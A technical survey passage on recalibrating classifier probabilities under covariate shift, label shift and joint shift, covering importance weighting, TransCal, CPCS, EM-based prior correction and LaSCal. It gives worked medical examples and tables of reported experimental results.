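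Even when covariate shift holds, learning from finite samples can be hard. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a result of Ben-David and Urner for problems with a finite number of possible inputs. The combined size of the source and target samples must grow at least as fast as the square root of that number, even when every input is at least half as likely in the source distribution as in the target. The result is about learning an accurate classifier, not recalibrating an existing one, but importance weights for images are similarly hard to estimate because two samples rarely contain the same image.

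### Label shift: the same inputs for the same labels

Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the source's classes in new proportions:

$$q(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q(y=k)\,p(x\mid y=k)$$

The only unknowns are the $K$ proportions. Suppose a detector flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without. If it flags 22% of the clinic's patients, the proportion $\pi$ with pneumonia solves $0.9\pi+0.05(1-\pi)=0.22$, so $\pi$ is 20%. Bayes' rule then gives $q(y\mid x)$, which we can use to calculate the calibration error. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) develops an estimator for this setting, and other methods use the estimated proportions to recalibrate.

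Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the class proportions in the target mixture have a unique solution if, and in general only if, the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent. This means that no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. For example, if X-rays of disease C looked exactly like an equal mixture of X-rays of diseases A and B, a clinic with only C would produce the same distribution of images as one with equal numbers of A and B.

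Lipton and colleagues point out that one can check a version of this condition on source data. An invertible confusion matrix (the table of the classifier's predicted classes against true classes) is enough. They also require the source to contain every class in the target, so the target can't include new diseases.

Unlike covariate shift, label shift can be partly tested without target labels. Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the source inputs to match the estimated target class proportions, then comparing them with the target inputs. Given enough data, the noisier laboratory's results would fail this test, because no mixture of the original test values for sick and healthy patients has the same spread. But passing the test does not prove label shift. Tasche (2023) notes in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that data without target labels cannot distinguish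 label shift from covariate shift.

The choice can matter a lot in the original blood test example. Suppose the target values are distributed exactly like those from a mixture of 20% sick and 80% healthy patients.

| | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are sick | 20% | 33% |
| "Sick" predictions at $x=1$ that are right | 65% | 88% |
| "Healthy" predictions at $x=-1$ that are right | 97% | 88% |
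| Overall accuracy | 84% | 84% |

The classifier outputs 0.88 at both values, so it needs correcting under label shift but not under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues (2022) use two Gaussian classes to show that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under both assumptions. The two accuracies are equal for the classifier here, and their claim that the accuracies differ for every classifier rests on a sign error. Their conclusion still holds for other classifiers, such as one that labels everyone healthy, which has an error of 20% under label shift and 33% under covariate shift.

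The choice of assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with predicting causes from effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. Neither assumption holds if an unobserved factor influences both inputs and labels. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) compares its untestable shift assumptions to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in causal studies, and concludes that background knowledge is critical.

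*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) presents a method for checking a proposed correction against a few target labels as they arrive. The method can confirm that the correction is consistent with those labels, but it does not estimate the size of the shift.

### When inputs and class proportions both shift

Assuming that either kind of shift may occur, or both, seems safer but gives up identification. Factorizable joint shift allows the ratio of target to source density to be any product $u(x)\,v(y)$. Tasche's 2026 paper shows that this is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For any choice of $v$, setting

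$$u(x)=\frac{q(x)}{\sum_k p(x,y=k)\,v(k)}$$

reproduces the target inputs exactly, so they provide no information about $v$. With two classes, the true log-odds on the target are the source log-odds plus $\log(v(1)/v(0))$. This is the constant term that temperature scaling cannot adjust. For the blood test at $x=1$, a ratio $v(1)/v(0)$ of 1 gives an 88% chance of disease, a ratio of 1/4 gives 65%, and a ratio of 4 gives 97%. All three fit the same unlabeled data.

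*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) restores identification with a narrower assumption called sparse joint shift. The labels and a few features may change together, but the remaining features keep the same distribution given the label and the changed features. For example, customers may become more likely to leave a company in some states and less likely in others, while those who leave within a given state look the same as before. The remaining features must still distinguish the classes, in the same sense of linear independence. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. As with label shift, the assumption concerns target labels, which are unobserved.

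### Prediction sets and the labels they need

A classifier can also express uncertainty with a prediction set, a list of plausible labels such as "bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia". A common rule scores how poorly each class fits the input and includes the class if its score is below a threshold for that class. Class-conditional coverage of 90% means that, for each class, the set contains the true label for at least 90% of the inputs from that class.

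Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that no method can use unlabeled inputs to certify efficient class-conditional prediction sets when the shift is unrestricted. Suppose 20% of target images show an unfamiliar pattern. In one scenario all of them are bacterial pneumonia, and in another none are. In both scenarios, another 20% of images are bacterial pneumonia but look familiar. To reach 90% coverage of bacterial pneumonia in the first scenario, a method must include that label for at least 80% of the unfamiliar images. Because the unlabeled images are the same in both scenarios, the method also includes those labels in the second, where they are all unnecessary and add an average of at least $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ labels per image.

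Target labels solve this problem, but it can take many of them. Han and colleagues' procedure needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$ labels per class to estimate every class's threshold to within $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes about four times as many. They prove that this rate is the best possible when the number of labels per class is equal and fixed in advance. With $m$ labels from a class, there is a chance of $0.9^m$ that even the largest observed score is below the correct threshold for 90% coverage. To keep that chance small enough to guarantee all classes jointly with 95% confidence, the procedure needs at least 42 labels per class for two classes, 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345. Rare classes require labeling many more examples, since finding 74 cases of a disease that affects 1% of patients takes 7,400 randomly chosen patients on average.

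Just above the minimum, the sets are valid but large. In a test on recognising 60 human actions performed by new people, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds, which were fitted to the same labels but lack the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, the sets were still 2.25 times as large.

Thresholds set from source labels alone gave mixed results. When Han and colleagues moved a classifier from clip art to photographs, a single source threshold covered 98% of images overall but only 19% of those in the worst class. Setting a separate source threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage to 86%. In a move from sketches to photographs, however, separate thresholds lowered average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78% and made the prediction sets almost three times as large.

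Class-conditional coverage of prediction sets concerns all inputs with a given true label, while calibration concerns all inputs with a given reported probability, so neither guarantees the other. If 5% of patients are sick, a model that gives everyone a 5% chance of disease is perfectly calibrated, but a set containing only its most likely label, "healthy", covers 95% of patients overall and none of the sick ones. Conversely, a set with 90% coverage does not give the probability of each label in it. In a two-class problem, changing the temperature and refitting the thresholds leaves the sets unchanged, however badly calibrated the probabilities become.

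Including every class also makes a prediction set safe without any target labels, but the set is then uninformative. Probabilities have no such fallback. In the two-worlds example, no single number is correct in both worlds, and even reporting the base rate requires knowing the target's class proportions.

The number of labels needed for prediction sets therefore does not apply to recalibration. Luo and colleagues' method for choosing a temperature needs only the overall accuracy on the target data. About 385 randomly chosen labels are enough to estimate this accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of classes.

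## Importance-weighted recalibration when only the inputs shift

Importance-weighted recalibration uses labelled source examples to fit a temperature for the target. It weights each example by the ratio of its input's density in the target to its density in the source, and otherwise works like temperature scaling. The method assumes covariate shift and a source that covers all of the target's inputs.

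### The weighted loss

Let $\ell_T(x,y)$ be the loss on one example, such as the NLL, after dividing the logits by $T$. The best temperature for the target minimises the average of this loss over target data. Multiplying and dividing by the source density turns that average into one over source data:

$$\mathbb E_q[\ell_T]=\int\sum_y \ell_T(x,y)\,\frac{q(x)\,q(y\mid x)}{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}\,p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx=\mathbb E_p[w(X)\,\ell_T(X,Y)]$$

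Under covariate shift, $q(y\mid x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ are equal, so they cancel in the ratio of target to source joint densities, leaving the importance weight $w(x)$. The average of $w(x_i)\,\ell_T(x_i,y_i)$ over held-out source examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss for every $T$, without using target labels. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) points out that the weights depend only on the two input distributions, which we can estimate from unlabeled data.

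In the earlier X-ray example, the source's two-to-one ratio of easy to hard images is reversed at the target hospital, so the weights are 0.5 for easy images and 2 for hard ones. Suppose the source has labels for 200 easy images, 180 of them classified correctly, and 100 hard ones, 60 of them classified correctly. The weighted number of correct predictions is $0.5\times180+2\times60=210$, and the total weight is $0.5\times200+2\times100=300$. Dividing the two gives 70%, which is the classifier's accuracy on the target.

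### Estimating the weights

Estimating the density of images is very hard, but a classifier that tells source from target inputs gives the ratio of the two densities directly. Pampari and Ermon recalibrate as follows:

1. Split the labelled source data. Train the classifier on one part and hold out the other.
2. Train a second classifier, the discriminator, on unlabeled inputs from both domains to tell which domain each came from. It usually receives features computed by the first network instead of raw pixels.
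3. For each held-out source example, take the discriminator's probability $d(x)$ that the input came from the target and compute
$$\hat w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}$$
where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target inputs used to train the discriminator.
4. Find the temperature that minimises the weighted loss on the held-out examples.
5. Divide the logits of target inputs by that temperature.

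The formula in step 3 is Bayes' rule. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, a probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and 0.8 gives a weight of 4. Near 1, the formula magnifies small errors in the probability, since 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that such weights can be sensitive to the discriminator's own calibration. Recalibrating the discriminator is easier than recalibrating the classifier, though, because the domain of every input is known and ordinary methods apply.

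*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a discriminator with nearly the lowest possible loss gives usable weights if you truncate the largest ones. A single discriminator may not be enough if the domains are very different. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) lists a remedy called telescoping ratio estimation, which builds the ratio from several smaller steps between intermediate distributions.

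### Effective sample size

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as a weighted sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 held-out examples have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The weights sum to 995 and their squares sum to 25,247.5, so the effective sample size is 995²/25,247.5, or about 39. The standard error of an accuracy near 80% rises from 1.3 percentage points to about 6. The ten heavily weighted examples have half of the total weight, so one more mistake among them lowers the weighted accuracy by five points.

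Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 shrinks the large weights. Taking square roots in this example increases the effective sample size to 597. But the ten examples that represent half of the target population now have only 9% of the weight, so most of the correction is lost. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between correcting the shift and inflating the variance. The best exponent depends on factors unknown in practice, such as the severity of the shift and the accuracy of the estimated weights.

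High-dimensional inputs make the problem much worse. Suppose an input has $d$ independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and the mean of each is half a standard deviation higher on the target. The average squared weight is then $e^{d/4}$, so 1,000 source examples are worth about $1{,}000/e^{d/4}$. That is 779 examples with one feature, 82 with ten and 7 with twenty. Image networks often compute hundreds or thousands of features. The average squared weight can be infinite even when every target input is possible on the source. This happens if a Gaussian feature keeps its mean but doubles its variance. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes either that the weights are bounded or that they are known exactly.

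### Known and estimated weights

Pampari and Ermon first tested weighting on simulated shifts with known weights. They trained small networks to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed the ratio of the two classes between source and target. If the ratio goes from 1:4 to 4:1, examples of the first class get a weight of 4 and those of the second get 0.25. The table gives the ECE on the target, averaged over ten random data splits.

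| Class ratio, source to target | No recalibration | Source temperature | Weighted temperature | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 to 4:1 | 13.4% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 2:5 to 3:4 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5:1 to 1:3 | 14.2% | 14.4% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 2:3 to 5:1 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

With correct weights, recalibrating with source labels worked almost as well as recalibrating with target labels. Pampari and Ermon call the shifts in this experiment covariate shifts, but the weights depend on the class, which makes these label shifts in the sense used here. The two kinds of shift coincide only if every image's class is unambiguous. The experiment is a fair test of weighting with correct weights, but it provides little evidence about whether a discriminator can find those weights.

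Adding random noise to the weights gradually removed the benefit, and enough noise made the weighted temperature worse than no recalibration. Weighting could also do worse than ordinary temperature scaling when there were few held-out examples.

Pampari and Ermon then estimated the weights on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of object shown in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. They used all 12 pairings of source and target, with networks already adapted to the target's unlabeled images. Their results average to an ECE of 9.6% with a source temperature, 9.8% with a weighted one and 3.6% with a temperature fitted on target labels. Weighting lowered ECE in six pairings and raised it in the other six.

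Estimated weights improved Platt scaling more, here a logistic regression with many parameters fitted to the classifier's outputs. Fitted on the source without weights, Platt scaling had an average ECE of 13.4%, worse than the unadjusted network's 10.3%. Weighting reduced its ECE to 8.8%. On another dataset, weighting cut the ECE of temperature scaling from 13.6% to 3.9% when the source was webcam pictures and the target was Amazon product pictures, but raised it from 4.5% to 8.1% when the two were swapped. Pampari and Ermon suggest that the discriminator may have overfitted because the Amazon set is much larger, or that there were too few held-out examples.

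### Making the domains overlap

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried to keep the weights small by changing the features. They trained an extra layer whose output supports accurate classification but does not let a discriminator distinguish source from target. They then froze this layer, trained a new discriminator on its output, recalibrated it with its own temperature and used the resulting weights. Later papers call the method CPCS.

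The loss is a weighted Brier score, which Park and colleagues derived from an upper bound on the target calibration error. Their derivation adds one half to every weight, so every source example keeps a positive weight. The other part of the bound is the discriminator's avoidable squared error multiplied by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. For $U=50$ the multiplier is about 6.8 million, so although the bound motivates the algorithm, it is too loose to guarantee anything about a particular classifier.

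Park and colleagues tested shifts between three sets of digits (MNIST and USPS, both handwritten, and SVHN, photographs of house numbers) and between pictures of office objects from different sources. These are some of their results for ECE, averaged over ten runs:

| Source to target | No recalibration | Source temperature | Weights only | Alignment and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
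| MNIST to USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Camera to Amazon pictures | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

Weights alone greatly improved calibration from USPS to MNIST but worsened it from MNIST to SVHN. In the last row, alignment accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since alignment without weights gave 21.4%. Park and colleagues found that the weight of the same example varied greatly between runs on the same training data. From MNIST to SVHN, most weights were close to zero, which left very few relevant examples, and the ECE of the full method had a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

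Alignment also assumes that the chance of each label given the features is the same in both hospitals. This can fail even when the chance given the *image* is the same. Suppose the new features no longer distinguish easy X-rays from hard ones. Source and target then look identical, so every weight is 1, and the classifier still outputs 0.8 at the hospital where 0.7 is correct.

### TransCal: correcting bias and variance

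Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, observed that adapting networks to a target's unlabeled images made them more accurate on the target but worse calibrated. Their method, TransCal, weights the ECE instead of the Brier score, because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. This weakens the theory somewhat, because the derivation above applies to losses averaged over single examples. ECE takes absolute values of averages over bins, so its weighted estimate is not exactly unbiased.

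TransCal raises the importance weights to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to reduce the bias from estimating them badly. It chooses $\lambda$ and the temperature together by minimising the estimated calibration error. This criterion is questionable because a lower estimate may only mean that the method has stopped correcting for the shift. With $\lambda=0$, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the ordinary source ECE, which temperature scaling can often bring close to zero. Statisticians more commonly choose such an exponent with a separate criterion, such as cross-validation with the full weights.

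To reduce variance, TransCal uses control variates, which are quantities that vary along with the estimate but have a known average. Importance weights should average 1. If those in a sample average 1.2, and samples with high average weights tend to give high error estimates, the method lowers its estimate. It then makes a similar adjustment using the classifier's accuracy on the source, which should equal its confidence there if it is calibrated. The first adjustment is poorly suited to weights altered by the exponent, because they no longer average 1. In the example with 1,000 source examples, taking square roots lowers the average to 0.77.

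TransCal nevertheless did well in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Over nine Office-Home shifts, the average ECE was 26.8% without recalibration, 19.8% with CPCS, 16.8% with a source temperature, 13.5% with TransCal and 6.2% with the oracle temperature. TransCal's ECE rose to 14.5% without the exponent and to 18.6% without the control variates, so most of the gain came from reducing variance. On product reviews, with classifiers trained on one kind of product and used on another, TransCal averaged 5.9%, compared with 9.2% for a source temperature and 2.2% for the oracle.

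### A different temperature for each input

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, put the density ratio into the classifier itself. The approach comes from a game in which a predictor tries to minimise its loss on target inputs while an adversary chooses the labels. The adversary must keep certain averages of the features within each class the same as in the source data. The predictor's best strategy is

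$$\hat p(y\mid x)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,z_y(x)\right)$$

where $z_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$. Each input thus has its own temperature, equal to its importance weight. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, confidence is 0.67 for an input that is equally common in both domains. It falls to 0.51 if the input is twice as common on the target, and rises to 0.87 if it is half as common.

The method lowers confidence on inputs that are rare in the source as a precaution against the worst case, without estimating accuracy. Confidence therefore falls even if the classifier is perfectly reliable on those inputs. Wang, Liu and their co-authors report that the method tends to be underconfident. It also requires retraining, because the discriminator and the classifier are trained together. The discriminator is trained partly on the classification loss, so its output may not match the true density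 ratio.

One test used ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet. For the images that the fewest people had matched to their label, the ECE was 26.9% without recalibration, 26.2% with temperature scaling and 1.3% with the robust method. For images with a mid-range match rate, it was 13.4%, 12.8% and 0.12%. The 0.12% is surprisingly small, because sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier a measured error of about 0.4% on 10,000 predictions made with a confidence of 0.6. The result needs replication before readers rely on it heavily.

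### Tests by other researchers

The weighting methods did less well when other groups ran them. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) applied CPCS and TransCal to a network trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on black-and-white sketches of the same objects. Few photographs look like sketches, so the source and target inputs had little overlap. The ECE was 22.3% without recalibration and 16.1% with a source temperature, but 38.8% with CPCS and 52.2% with TransCal. On the version of ImageNetV2 closest to the original, where the shift is much smaller, the ECE was 4.8% with a source temperature, 5.3% with CPCS and 12.3% with TransCal.

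Adapting the network to the target first did not reliably solve the problem. In Salvador and colleagues' tests on Office-Home, TransCal's ECE averaged 11.3%, compared with 13.9% for both CPCS and a source temperature. But on a shift from computer-rendered objects to real photographs, TransCal was worse than a source temperature for all six adaptation methods they tried. With one of them, TransCal's ECE was 25.9%, whereas its inventors had reported 16.1% for the same method and dataset. Salvador and colleagues measured calibration on target images not used during adaptation, which may explain part of the difference.

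Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, used the TransCal code to repeat the comparison on nine Office-Home shifts. With one adaptation method, the calibration error (measured with equally filled bins) averaged 16.7% for a temperature fitted on source labels, 24.4% for CPCS, 22.1% for TransCal and 5.2% for a temperature fitted on target labels. Weighting did worse because it moved the temperature in the wrong direction. The average temperature was 2.86 when fitted on target labels and 1.87 when fitted on source labels, but weighting lowered it to 1.46 for CPCS and 1.57 for TransCal.

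Penso and Goldberger investigated the failure on the shift from artworks to clip art. They sorted the source images into five groups by how much they resembled the target, and found that the network was about equally accurate on all five and less accurate on the target. Weights based on this resemblance cannot correct such a gap, because reweighting groups with similar accuracies barely changes the average. Either the source contains no images like the difficult target ones, which violates the overlap requirement, or similar images are harder to classify on the target, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

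Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, also criticise these methods for depending on similar domains, and note that unlabeled target data may not be available when a classifier needs recalibrating. Even when it is available, the weights suit only one target, so a hospital that replaces its scanner has to collect new images, train a new discriminator and fit a new temperature. Dong and colleagues (2026), who compare several of these methods experimentally, add that all of them address only top-label calibration.

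*Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that weighting achieves calibration in the limit of infinite data if the weights are well behaved enough and we can estimate them accurately. It calls the problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and can be arbitrarily badly behaved.

Importance weighting cannot correct for a change in the probability of a label given the input, however much data is available. At the noisier laboratory from the blood-test example, the correct temperature is 2, but importance weighting would give 1 even with perfect weights. The classifier's probabilities are correct for the source at every test value, so a temperature of 1 minimises the expected source loss at each value and therefore any weighted average of those losses.

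## Recalibration when class proportions shift

Under label shift, the new class proportions are enough to correct for a change in the probability of a label given the input, which importance weighting can't do.

### The correction for new proportions

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule, which gives

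$$p(x\mid y=k)=\frac{p(y=k\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y=k)},\qquad q(x\mid y=k)=\frac{q(y=k\mid x)\,q(x)}{q(y=k)}$$

Label shift makes the two left-hand sides equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for $q(y=k\mid x)$ gives the source probability times the class weight $w_k=q(y=k)/p(y=k)$, times $p(x)/q(x)$. This last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

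$$q(y=k\mid x)=\frac{w_k\,p(y=k\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(y=j\mid x)}$$

Suppose half of the source patients are sick, and the classifier gives a patient a 0.8 probability of being sick. At a clinic where 10% are sick, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for sick and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for healthy. Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by these weights gives 0.16 for sick and 0.36 for healthy, so the corrected probability of being sick is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. This correction is the same as adding $\log w_k$ to the logit of each class $k$.

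The correction doesn't require the true probability for each input. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class also stays the same, so the derivation still holds with the vector of scores in place of $x$. If the scores are canonically calibrated on the source and the weights are right, the corrected scores are calibrated on the target. But the correction can magnify existing errors. If 80% of the source patients who receive a score of 0.9 are sick, the formula turns 0.9 into 0.5 when the right answer is 0.31, so the error grows from 0.10 to 0.19.

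### Two ways to estimate the proportions

Suppose the classifier reports only 0.8 or 0.2, both calibrated on the source, and gives the high score to 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. At the clinic with 10% prevalence, $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2=26\%$ of patients get the high score, and this percentage is all we can observe in the unlabeled data.

One approach inverts the confusion matrix, as in the earlier pneumonia example, where solving $0.8\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.26$ gives a prevalence $\pi$ of 10%. With $K$ classes there are $K$ such equations. The estimate depends on how often the classifier predicts each class, so the classifier's probabilities don't need to be well calibrated. But the estimate is noisy when the classifier is weak. If 60% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones got the high score, each percentage point of sampling error in the observed share of high scores would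 move the estimate by five points. A regularised version called RLLS reduces the noise by pulling the class weights toward 1.

The other approach, which Saerens and colleagues introduced for this problem, is expectation maximisation (EM):

1. Start with the source proportions.
2. Correct every target score with the formula above, using the current proportions.
3. Average the corrected scores to get new proportions.
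4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

In the example, the estimated prevalence falls from 50% to 36%, 27%, 22% and 18%, and eventually settles at 10%. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the log-likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is global.

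EM uses the scores themselves, so it needs them to be calibrated. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and reports 0.9 and 0.1 where it should report 0.8 and 0.2:

| | Calibrated scores | Overconfident scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence estimated by EM | 10% | 20% |
| Prevalence from the confusion matrix | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected high score, using EM | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Corrected high score, using the confusion matrix | 0.31 | 0.50 |

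The confusion matrix still gives the right prevalence, but the corrected probability is wrong because the formula starts from a wrong score. In their 2020 paper on label shift, Garg and colleagues analyse a similar two-score classifier and show that EM's error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. They also prove that calibrating each class's probability separately does not guarantee that EM recovers the right proportions.

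With well-calibrated scores, EM is usually more accurate than inverting the confusion matrix, because the matrix counts a prediction made at 0.51 the same as one made at 0.99. Garg and colleagues measured squared errors 2 to 10 times lower for EM, depending on the size of the shift. When they gave EM only the predicted classes, the two methods did about equally well.

Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on equal numbers of two simulated classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, expectation-maximization (EM) estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM estimated 18% to 25% and the confusion-matrix method 22% to 31%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimates raised accuracy on the diabetes data from 67% to 76%. Saerens and colleagues did not measure calibration after the correction.

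### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is often not enough to prepare a network for EM. It can leave the average probability of a class above or below that class's actual frequency, even on source data. Alexandari and colleagues add a bias $b_k$ for each class:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T+b_j}}$$

Alexandari and colleagues choose the temperature $T$ and the class biases $b_k$ together by minimising the NLL on held-out source data. The derivative of the NLL with respect to $b_k$ is the average predicted probability of class $k$ minus its frequency, so the two are equal for every class at the minimum. EM's first step averages the predicted probabilities. If they average 12% for a class that makes up 10% of the source, EM will estimate a shift even in new source data. To guard against this, Alexandari and colleagues also use the average predicted probability,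 not the label frequency, as the source proportion in EM.

One experiment simulated severe label shifts on CIFAR-10 by drawing random class proportions in which a few classes dominate. With 8,000 held-out source images and 8,000 target images, the median squared error of EM's class weights was 0.0080 without calibration, 0.0069 after temperature scaling and 0.0002 after bias-corrected temperature scaling. The best confusion-matrix method had an error of about 0.0009 in all three cases. On CIFAR-100, RLLS was slightly better than EM when the shift was mild and the samples were large.

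Alexandari and colleagues also ran a test on photographs of retinas, graded by the severity of diabetic eye disease. They resampled the test images so that 50% of the eyes were healthy, compared with 73% in the source data. With 1,500 held-out images, the EM correction raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points after bias-corrected scaling and by 2.7 points after temperature scaling. They computed ECE and NLL only on unshifted test data, so these experiments support the estimated class proportions and the accuracy gain but do not measure calibration on the target.

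### LaSCal: estimating and minimising target calibration error

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, estimate class-wise calibration error on the target without target labels. For each class $k$ they sort the scores $\hat p_k$ into bins and estimate how often class $k$ occurs among the target examples in bin $B$:

$$\hat P_q(y=k\mid \hat p_k\in B)=\hat w_k\cdot\frac{\text{share of source examples with }y=k\text{ and }\hat p_k\in B}{\text{share of target examples with }\hat p_k\in B}$$

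In the example with two scores, 40% of source patients are sick and have the high score, the weight for sick patients is 0.2, and 26% of target patients have the high score. The estimated frequency of sickness among target patients with the high score is therefore $0.2\times0.40/0.26=0.31$, which is correct. The estimated calibration error is the squared difference between each target score and the estimated frequency in its bin, averaged over the target examples and the classes. LaSCal chooses the temperature that minimizes this error.

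The estimator worked well on images of lymph nodes, where the task was to detect tumours. The source had five negative images for every positive one, and the estimates stayed close to the errors computed with labels even when the target had four positives for every negative. About 4,000 examples were enough for an accurate estimate, and smaller samples tended to give estimates that were too high.

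However, estimating calibration error without target labels requires reasonable class weights. For one CIFAR-100 network, the error computed with labels was 65.7 on the paper's scale. The estimate was 64.0 with weights from RLLS but over 134,000 with weights from plain confusion-matrix inversion, so Popordanoska and colleagues use RLLS.

The tests of LaSCal used imbalanced sources and balanced targets from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Amazon reviews labelled by star rating, and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras). The table gives the class-wise error on the target, summed over classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four networks. HeadToTail is a covariate-shift method designed for imbalanced sources.

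| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Amazon | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 10.6 | 70.5 | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Source temperature | 4.9 | 28.5 | 6.1 | 17.3 |
| CPCS | 5.0 | 25.1 | 4.0 | 17.8 |
| TransCal | 6.5 | 56.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| HeadToTail | 4.8 | 27.4 | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Bias-corrected scaling | 4.4 | 26.4 | 3.1 | 19.3 |
| LaSCal | 4.6 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 14.7 |

LaSCal beat a temperature fitted on source data on all four datasets, but it led every other method by a large margin only on CIFAR-100. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that its temperatures there were much higher than those of related methods, and suspected that the optimisation was the cause. The error measure itself may be responsible, because it compares each score with the frequency in its bin. Scores that differ within a bin therefore add to the error even if they are all correct.

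Even a perfect classifier, which gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, would get an error of 85 on the paper's scale in a balanced set of 100 classes. With 15 equally filled bins, the top bin for each class holds 6.7% of the images, and only 15% of those belong to the class. The formula compares every score in that bin with 0.15, whether the score is near 1 or near 0. Flattening all the classifier's probabilities to about 0.01 would lower the error to 14, so the CIFAR-100 result is poor evidence of better calibration. The problem is smaller with fewer classes. For top-label calibration, LaSCal had an error of 0.4 on Amazon and 0.8 on iWildCam, compared with 2.2 and 1.8 with a source temperature.

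Because LaSCal adjusts only a temperature, it can't apply the correction for new proportions. In the earlier blood-test example with fewer sick patients, the calibrated scores are 0.8 and 0.2 and the best temperature is 1, so the high score stays at 0.8 instead of falling to 0.31. The full correction would remove this error, but the comparison above does not seem to include it. Popordanoska and colleagues describe their bias-corrected baseline as calibrating on the source distribution, which suggests that they did not multiply its probabilities by the class weights.

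### Updating the proportions one example at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, which estimates class proportions by counting predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. It first accepts the most confident target predictions and counts how many fall in each class. It then goes through the remaining examples from most to least confident, corrects each prediction with the current proportions, and adds the most likely class to the count. Finally, it corrects all the predictions with the resulting proportions and counts again.

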